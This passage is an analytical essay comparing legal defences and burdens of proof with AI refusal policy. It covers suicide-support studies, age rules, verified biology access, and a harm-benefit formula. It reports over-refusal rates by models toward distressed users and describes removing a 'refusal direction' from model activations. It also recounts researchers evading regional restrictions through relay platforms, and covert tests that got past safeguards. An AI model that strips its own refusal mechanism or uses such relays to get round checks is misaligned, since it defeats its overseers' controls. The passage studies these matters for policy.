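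The system can refuse without criticising her. Li and colleagues found that when most recent models refuse, they usually describe the request or its purpose as wrong. Here the system can say that it won't help with the lock because the man would gain from it, and that what is happening to her is not her fault.

This answer may not be enough if the man is holding a knife to her brother in the next room and will use it before the police can arrive. A friend who could see the knife would have a strong argument for forcing the neighbour's door. His argument would rest on the balance of harms, as the father's does, and not on the woman's fear. An AI system that has only her typed account will seldom have evidence as strong as the friend's.

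If the man instead demanded that she stab the neighbour, the Code might still excuse her. But the stabbing would not be the lesser harm, and nobody should tell her how to do it.

### Insanity, infancy and innocent agents

In January 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot Edward Drummond, private secretary to the British prime minister, Robert Peel, apparently mistaking him for Peel. M'Naghten believed the Tories were persecuting him. The jury acquitted him on grounds of insanity, and after a public outcry the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law.

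Under the M'Naghten rules, the insanity defence requires that a disease of the mind gave the accused such a defect of reason that he either did not know the nature and quality of his act or did not know that it was wrong. The Model Penal Code's test also covers a person who knew that the act was wrong but, because of mental disease or defect, lacked substantial capacity to obey the law.

The law mostly uses age to decide whether a child can be guilty of a crime. The old common law treated a child under seven as incapable of crime, and presumed the same of a child under fourteen unless the prosecution proved otherwise. England and Wales now set the minimum age at ten. Under either rule, no court could convict a six-year-old who wants to copy a heist from a cartoon.

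An adult who lifted a child through a neighbour's window to unlock the door would still be a burglar. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent, meaning a blameless person whom someone else uses to commit a crime. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Neither the nurse nor the child meant any harm, and the court treated the mother as the murderer.

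The Code's version of the rule applies only if the guilty person causes the innocent one to act. *Justification* gives the example of a bystander who shouts encouragement to an attacker later found to be insane. It would be implausible to say that the shouting caused the attack. *Justification* favours treating the attack as an offence for which the attacker is not to blame, which makes the bystander an ordinary accomplice.

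An AI system that answers a child's question is not using her to commit a crime, so innocent agency does not describe its position. But innocent agency cases show that a helper can't rely on the other person's lack of blame. If anything, the helper should take more care, because he may be the only one who understands what could happen. A gunsmith who had heard M'Naghten's delusions of persecution would have had an excellent reason not to sell him a pistol, even though the same delusions later led to his acquittal.

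Low competence strengthens the case for withholding help when the help is dangerous and the person is less able than most to foresee or control the danger. It is not a reason to withhold everything. A six-year-old alone in a burning house needs to know how to unlock the front door, and a man with mild dementia may need a clearer explanation of his tablets rather than a refusal.

### Replying to someone who is suicidal

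A helper can have strong reasons to withhold something from a person who has committed no offence. The Suicide Act 1961 ended the crime of suicide in England and Wales but made assisting another person's suicide an offence, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. It would still be a serious mistake for a system to stop talking to anyone who mentions suicide.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested how eight language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They used 1,504 posts from a Reddit support forum, 1,500 from a dataset for detecting self-harm and 243 from X. Each model received every post alone, with labels describing signs of suicidal distress or self-harm, with instructions that clinicians had helped write, and with both the labels and the instructions.

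The instructions set out three levels of concern. At the highest, the model should express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, explain how to reach emergency services and a crisis line, and encourage the person to contact someone they trust. It should then gently ask whether they are safe. The whole reply should be under about 150 words. The instructions forbid general advice and any attempt to talk people out of their feelings.

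Another model, GPT-5-nano, graded the replies with no information about which model or version had produced them. A reply counted as a refusal if it declined outright, only referred the person elsewhere or did not engage with what they had written. GPT-5-nano also checked each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information. The table shows some of the results for the Reddit posts. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of replies that were refusals and the second is the percentage with at least one fault.

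| Model | Post alone | With labels | With clinicians' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5 / 49.3 | 18.6 / 59.4 | 10.7 / 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 / 55.5 | 1.2 / 71.8 | 1.4 / 2.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9 / 51.7 | 0.2 / 64.4 | 0.3 / 3.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4 / 17.8 | 0.6 / 18.6 | 0.3 / 2.2 |

Frequent refusal was mainly limited to two small models, but all eight often gave faulty replies. Labels made Llama far more willing to engage but also made its replies worse. With labels, 63.2% of Gemma's replies to the posts from X contained inaccurate information, up from 13.6%. The errors included recommending irrelevant support services and giving unsuitable advice to escalate. The clinicians' instructions alone significantly reduced faults in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

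Goel and colleagues also investigated why models refuse. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for ordinary harmful instructions and for harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a "refusal direction", *d*, which they scaled to length one. They could then remove it from any internal state *h*:

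*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

Removing the refusal direction cut Llama's refusals of harmful instructions from 87% to 2%. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include every one that Llama had refused, refusals fell from 34.0% to 0.3%. So the mechanism that makes Llama refuse harmful instructions also contributes to its refusals of people in distress, though this does not prove that Llama mistakes their posts for harmful instructions. Llama answered more often without the direction, but the share of replies with faults rose from 48.2% to 71.9%, and fewer replies acknowledged the risk of suicide.

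The large improvement from the clinicians' instructions may be partly due to brevity, because a short reply with no general advice has fewer opportunities to go wrong. The automated judge also could not measure whether a suicidal person would have found the reply helpful. The posts were single messages, mostly written for other people, so the study doesn't show what happens over a long conversation with a chatbot.

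The study did not separately test requests for a method of suicide. Goel and colleagues accept that a model may firmly refuse such a request, but argue that it need not also refuse to discuss the person's distress. A system can withhold the method and still respond to what the person has said about their life, ask whether they are safe and help them reach someone. OpenAI's example of the man who has lost his job and asks where to buy a rope follows this approach.

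### Rules for minors

OpenAI published its under-18 principles in December 2025 and places them among its hard rules, which neither users nor developers can switch off. The principles put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals. Under them, the model should encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what it can do. It should also take extra care with subjects like self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual role play.

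To apply these rules, a company has to know who is under 18. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates this from a user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how they use ChatGPT. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage rules. An adult misclassified as a teenager can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

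This kind of rule depends on who is asking, but uses age as a rough substitute for competence. A careful 17-year-old gets less help than a reckless 19-year-old, as with the legal age for buying alcohol. Estimating age adds a second source of error. Suppose a service has 90 million adult users and 10 million minors, and its system identifies 90% of the minors but misclassifies 5% of the adults. The system would miss a million minors and restrict 4.5 million adults, who would make up a third of everyone under the teenage rules.

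Adults mistaken for children have to give up some privacy to correct the error. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which many of those users had sent to appeal against decisions about their age. An adult who refuses to send a selfie has done nothing wrong but remains under rules meant for children. Companies could reduce the harm by deleting the images immediately and keeping the restrictions narrow enough that most adults would hardly notice a mistake.

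Teenagers have privacy interests too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that the company would try to contact the parents of a teenager with suicidal thoughts. That could save a life, but it could also expose a teenager whose parents are causing the distress. Altman also wrote that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing. If a system applied that rule literally to a 15-year-old who said she wanted to die, it would refuse to talk with her about her feelings as well as refusing to give her a method. The later principles are better on this point because they direct the model to help her find support.

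A law that requires special care for children can discourage companies from learning users' ages. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots imposes some duties only towards users the operator knows are minors. A company that doesn't learn its users' ages can therefore avoid those duties, unless courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

### After the refusal

An excuse should seldom decide whether a system gives dangerous help. It should affect how the system declines and what it offers instead, and matter most if the company later considers sanctioning the user. A reviewer of a flagged conversation is looking back at what someone did, which is when Fletcher thinks excuses apply.

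The threatened woman's messages look like a burglar's. They mention a neighbour's house, a safe and a deadline, so an automated system could reasonably flag them. A ban would mistakenly treat her as a likely burglar. Fletcher (1974) argues in *The Individualization of Excusing Conditions* that an act done under duress seems attributable to the circumstances more than to the person's character. Her act therefore does not show what kind of person she is, and it is poor evidence that she will plan another burglary once the threat has gone. If the reviewer contacts the police, the report should describe her as a possible victim and include whatever she has said about the man.

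The six-year-old's case is easier. The company may close her account because she is too young to have one, but the notice should give her age as the reason and not accuse her of planning a burglary.

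## Unverified claims, burdens of proof and checked access

The best reason for an AI system to ignore a requester's story and decide by the subject of the request is that it usually can't test the story as a court can. But courts also hear cases in which nobody can establish what happened, so the law settles in advance which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Who has to prove what

Reginald Woolmington, a young English farm labourer, shot and killed his wife in December 1934. He said he had only been threatening to kill himself and the gun had gone off by accident. The judge told the jury to presume murder unless Woolmington satisfied them otherwise, and they convicted him. In *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), the House of Lords quashed the conviction. It held that the prosecution had to prove his intent as well as the killing, and that he needed only to leave the jury in reasonable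 doubt. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires the same standard of proof. The trial judge in that case had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112, while conceding that the evidence might not exclude reasonable doubt.

A defendant who raises a defence must first point to some evidence for it, which may be no more than his own testimony. Lawyers call this the burden of production. Until he meets it, prosecutors don't have to disprove the defence. At a burglary trial, for example, they need not begin by showing that the defendant didn't break in to rescue a trapped child. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who pleads necessity or duress carries only this burden, and the prosecution must then disprove the plea. *Ruan* treats a doctor's authority to prescribe in much the same way.

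The accused also has to prove some defences. Keshia Dixon had to show that duress was more likely than not, and a Canadian company that pleads due diligence must meet the same standard. A US federal defendant who pleads insanity needs "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard that Congress set in 1984, after a jury acquitted the man who shot President Reagan.

English law has long required people who say they hold a licence to prove it. In *R v Edwards* (1975), a man convicted of selling alcohol without a licence argued that the prosecution had never shown he lacked one. The Court of Appeal held that he had to prove he had one. The judges relied on the form of the statute, a ban with an exception for licence holders, but the result is also convenient because a publican can quickly produce his licence.

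Who carries the burden of proof depends largely on which mistake is worse and who can get the evidence. The prosecution carries the main burden because convicting an innocent person is so serious. The law is more likely to make an exception where the accused can easily produce the proof or is the only one who knows what happened.

OpenAI's instruction to assume good intentions when a person's purpose is unclear is rather like the presumption of innocence. A classifier that diverts every virology question puts the burden of proof on the virologist, who can never meet it unless the company offers her some way to apply for access.

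The burden of production is harder to copy in a chat. It works in court because a prosecutor can check a claim about a trapped child by calling the fire station, but a chat has no opposing party to check what the user says.

### When helping does more good than harm

A developer who can't tell requesters apart can still estimate whether answering all of them does more good than harm. Let *p* be the chance that a requester is malicious, *B* the benefit of the answer to a legitimate requester, and *H* the harm if a malicious one succeeds. Let *u* be the chance of success that the answer adds, beyond what the malicious person could have managed without it. The system should help if

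(1 − *p*)*B* > *p* × *u* × *H*

The left side is the expected benefit of answering, and the right side is the expected harm. Suppose that one requester in 10,000 is malicious and that the answer is worth 1 unit to each of the others, perhaps an hour saved. Answering all 10,000 is worthwhile if *uH*, the expected harm from answering the malicious person, is less than the 9,999 units of benefit to the others.

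For the front-door lock, *H* might be 500 units and *u* one in ten, since most burglars would get in anyway. That makes *uH* only 50, so the system should help. For a dangerous pathogen, *H* might be ten billion and *u* one in a thousand. Then *uH* is ten million, so the system should refuse.

All these figures are invented, but the two answers would stay the same even if *p* were far off. If one person in 100 asking about the lock were a burglar, the break-even value would fall to 99, which is still above 50. If only one person in a million asking about the pathogen were malicious, the break-even value would rise to about a million, which is still far below ten million. A better estimate of who is asking matters most for requests between these extremes.

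If the system learns something about the requester that changes the estimate, the new break-even value is the old one multiplied by the share of legitimate requesters who fit that information and divided by the share of malicious requesters who do. For example, if 60% of legitimate requesters and 90% of malicious ones claim a relevant profession, such a claim multiplies the value by two-thirds.

| What the system learns | Legitimate requesters who fit | Malicious requesters who fit | Break-even *uH* |
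|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 10,000 |
| The person claims a profession | 60% | 90% | 6,700 |
| The person claims none | 40% | 10% | 40,000 |
| The person passes a check | 95% | 1% | 950,000 |
| The person fails a check | 5% | 99% | 500 |

In this example the claim makes the person slightly more suspect, because people with something to hide have more reason to offer a cover story. Even if both groups made the claim equally often, the system couldn't use it to judge honesty. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because a liar can make them as easily as anyone else. A check is informative because most liars can't pass it.

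The percentages describe how people behave under one policy and would change under another, so they are not a good reason for the system to favour people who claim nothing. If it did, liars would notice and stop making claims too, and the advantage of silence would disappear.

A claim can still be useful if it indicates how much the answer is worth. If the people who say they are locksmiths need the answer twice as much as everyone else, the break-even value for them is about 13,300 instead of 6,700. The father's story is an extreme case. Suppose one legitimate requester in 10,000 really has a child trapped behind the door, half of the burglars falsely claim the same, and the answer is worth 1,000 units in a real emergency. There are then about two true stories for each false one, and the break-even value is about 2,000. A system that tells people how to open a front door should therefore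 help him, even though a third of such stories are lies. The same story wouldn't come close to justifying the answer about the pathogen.

Besides having uncertain inputs, the rule has a moral limitation. It adds up benefits and harms across people, so slight benefits to many can outweigh the harm of refusing one person something important, such as help with a treatment. Hart's objection to sacrificing careful people applies here too.

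### Why severe harm favours a broad rule

Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison. The pathogen calculation supports the opposite, refusing 9,999 legitimate requesters to stop a single malicious one. Convicting people on that basis would be grossly unjust, but it can be a reasonable basis for refusing requests, because each legitimate requester loses at most *B*, while the harm from helping the wrong person may have no comparable limit.

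Falling back to a weaker model reduces the requester's loss further, to the difference between the two models' answers. That difference may be small for a student but large for someone designing a drug.

The value of *u* can change while the people and their questions stay the same. Anthropic found in its 2025 evaluations that its models could not meaningfully help with dangerous biological research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. By August 2026, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. A virologist who got an answer in 2025 and was blocked in 2026 was no more suspicious the second time, but the answer had become more dangerous in the wrong hands.

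Biological attacks are too rare to provide reliable statistics for *p*, *u* or *H*. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a six-parameter model to divide such an attack into stages, and draws on past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. Dividing the problem this way at least shows which guess the result depends on. For instance, if *u* is tiny at every stage, even an enormous *H* may not justify a refusal.

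This is why severe harm doesn't justify refusing every request on a subject. Explaining a blood test, the sort of request that Fable 5's launch block caught, adds almost nothing to anyone's chance of making a weapon, so *uH* is close to zero however terrible the weapon would be.

A refusal also prevents less than *uH* if a determined person can get round it. *Artificial Intelligence*, released by the US Government Accountability Office in November 2026, reports that in the office's covert tests ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help an attacker, despite their safeguards. People with legitimate requests are less likely to try to get round a refusal, so a rule that can be evaded can place most of its burden on them. This is a reason to strengthen safeguards against severe harm and to drop weak safeguards against slight harm.

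### Five cases in which the purpose stayed unknown

A requester's conduct sometimes provides evidence that their words do not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its case studies concern researchers who used Claude for advanced biology with both medical and military applications. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that their subjects included bird flu, orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox) and toxins that don't spread from person to person.

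Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that in May 2026 a classifier flagged a request to write a grant proposal about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus with no licensed treatment. The proposal was for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, in this case making the virus more dangerous. Anthropic blocked the request and later found that the researchers had reached Claude through another company's platform, which bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and automatically sent rejected prompts to a different AI model.

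The company banned the accounts in all five cases, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and other AI developers what it had found. But it did not allege that the researchers meant any harm. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone intended to make a weapon, though he was concerned about gain-of-function research by a military institution. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the report before publication, thought it supported fears that bad actors were secretly seeking help from advanced AI, though the published facts are better evidence of secrecy than of bad intent.

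English judges give juries a standard warning about a defendant's lies, based on *R v Lucas* (1981). A lie can support the prosecution's case only if it was deliberate, concerned something that mattered to the case, and came from fear of the truth about the offence. People also lie out of shame, or to strengthen a true story they fear nobody will believe. Similarly, a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell its service has an innocent reason to use a relay, since it may be the only way to get the model.

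Concealment is still much better evidence than a claimed profession. If 80% of malicious researchers and 10% of legitimate ones hid their location, hiding would cut the break-even value from 10,000 to about 1,250. A person who hid would still almost certainly be legitimate, but the system should refuse any request with a *uH* above 1,250, and a more dangerous virus would far exceed that. The starting value for people who want to alter viruses may also be much lower than 10,000. A refusal can therefore be right even if no one has shown that the researchers wanted a weapon.

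A ban needs more support than a refusal, but Anthropic could ban researchers who had evaded the regional restrictions for that alone, whatever they wanted the virus for. Telling a government that they were building a weapon would be harder to defend. Anthropic appears instead to have shared the facts and admitted that it was uncertain about the purpose, which lets agencies with more information investigate.

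Anthropic also warned that sophisticated actors exploit biology's dual-use nature to keep "plausible deniability". If malicious experts can make every request look ordinary, and nearly all legitimate requests look ordinary anyway, an ordinary appearance is almost no evidence of innocence or guilt, and the companies need to find it elsewhere.

### Licences for biologists

Verified access gives wider permissions to requesters whose identity or institution the company has checked. It works much like the licence in *Edwards*, because the general rule is a prohibition and the person who wants an exception must show that it covers them.

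Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was working with the US government on a programme to give life-science professionals its Mythos models, which have fewer restrictions than Fable. It said the first participants had enrolled. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now takes applications. Anthropic says the programme gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 is open only to organisations the company has vetted.

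Verified scientists do not always get access to every model. Anthropic also offers free and discounted subscriptions to laboratories whose head has verified their position at an academic or non-profit institution, but it said that biology and chemistry researchers on that plan would still be limited to Opus models for the time being. The check's low standard does little harm when it is used to grant discounts, because it does not have to keep out dangerous people.

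OpenAI has several overlapping arrangements for checked access. Under one, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can use its mainline models for biology. The applicant must have a verifiable identity, a link to the organisation and authority to act for it, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. Permitted uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching.

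*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets out three principles that OpenAI applies to access to its specialised biology model. An organisation that uses the model must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, maintain controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI launched the model in April 2026 for large customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

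OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme, for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Their researchers get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block anything associated with weapons. That limit fits the arithmetic, because passing the check in the table greatly raises the break-even value, to 950,000, but this is still well below the ten million in the pathogen example.

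The estimate that only 1% of malicious applicants pass may also be too optimistic, because a state weapons programme can have a real laboratory, real scientists and a respectable mission statement. If half of the malicious applicants came from such places and passed, the break-even value would be only about 19,000. A check on institutions would also miss a dangerous employee at a legitimate laboratory. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army vaccine researcher with authorised access to anthrax, posted the spores that killed five people in 2001, although he died before prosecutors could try him.

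OpenAI tries to deal with this by requiring institutions to monitor their own staff. Applicants for the biology programme confirm, among other things, that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. False information on the form is a breach of contract by an identifiable organisation, so lying there has more serious consequences than making the same false claim in a chat.

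### Who cannot get a licence

The same requirements exclude people who pose no special danger. A retired virologist with forty years of experience has no institution to vouch for her. A one-person consultancy can't divide sensitive duties among several people. OpenAI's special access scheme is open to institutions with a contract and an account representative, which suits a large drug company better than a clinic in a poor country. An organisation in the biology programme must also cover OpenAI's losses if someone sues over use of its access that broke the terms, and a small laboratory may not be able to afford that risk.

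Nationality can also affect access. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for part of 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved. A government may have good grounds for controlling a dangerous technology, but a scientist in Nairobi studying an outbreak there would be hindered by a decision she had no say in.

The researchers excluded by these gaps would get nothing more under a flat refusal, so the gaps don't show that verified access is worse. But those researchers may be worse off relative to competitors who have a better model, and a company that has satisfied its largest customers has less reason to improve the rule for everyone else. Universities or professional societies could vouch for people outside institutions, as a hospital sometimes vouches for a visiting doctor. They would need something to lose, such as their own access,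 or their endorsements would soon be no more reliable than unverified claims.

Access can be granted in levels. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work. A similar arrangement in biology could give an independent researcher some dual-use help after a simple check, and reserve help with the most dangerous subjects for laboratories that have passed a thorough one.

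### Privacy and appeals

Approved applicants still give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days to monitor safety, and a drug company's may include molecules it has not yet patented. Anthropic is developing a system that would run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so that Anthropic need not retain it. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Monitoring data on the customer's infrastructure would protect trade secrets better, but a malicious institution would then control the machines that hold the evidence.

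A company can also collect less personal data. To decide whether someone may ask about viruses, it needs to know that a trustworthy body has checked her, but it may not need her home address or passport. A university could confirm that an account belongs to one of its virologists and withhold her name unless an investigation required it. Hackers could then steal less data from the company, but the company would depend more on how carefully the university had checked.

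Appeals matter because most people who fail a check are innocent. With the figures in the table, if 10,000 people apply and one is malicious, about 500 legitimate applicants fail along with the malicious one. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence of bad intent, and the company should say so when it rejects someone. Anthropic already tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken its rules.

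If the United States government refuses a builder an explosives licence, it has to give written reasons, and the builder can ask for a hearing and, if that fails, go to court. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or end access to its biology programme at its sole discretion and without a refund. A private company ordinarily has no duty to explain why it turned away a customer, and a full explanation might teach a malicious applicant how to pass next time. But if two or three companies control access to the best research tools, losing access may harm a biologist as much as losing a licence. The companies could at least have a second person review the decision and tell the applicant which document was missing.

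Allowing appeals also adds some risk. Suppose everyone who fails the check appeals, and a second, independent check is as accurate as the first. The break-even value for people who fail once and then pass is about 48,000, nearly five times the value for an unknown requester but only a twentieth of the value for someone who passed the first time. These people could reasonably get a middle level of access until they provide further evidence.

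### Asking questions

An AI system can sometimes gather evidence by asking a question. "Why do you want to know?" is a poor one, because a liar can easily make up an answer and an honest person has to justify an ordinary request.

Answers to technical questions are somewhat harder to fake. A locksmith can say which kind of cylinder he is looking at, and a virologist can describe the containment in her laboratory. But a malicious expert can answer as well as an honest one, and a novice can ask another chatbot. At best, such questions would slow down the least capable liars, and they would also shut out honest beginners.

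Questions about what the person needs are more useful, because the system can act on the answer without being sure it is true. If it asks someone at a locked door whether anybody inside is in danger, the father will mention his daughter, and the system can then give him the advice about the fire service and the window. A burglar who invents a daughter gets the same reply and learns nothing new.
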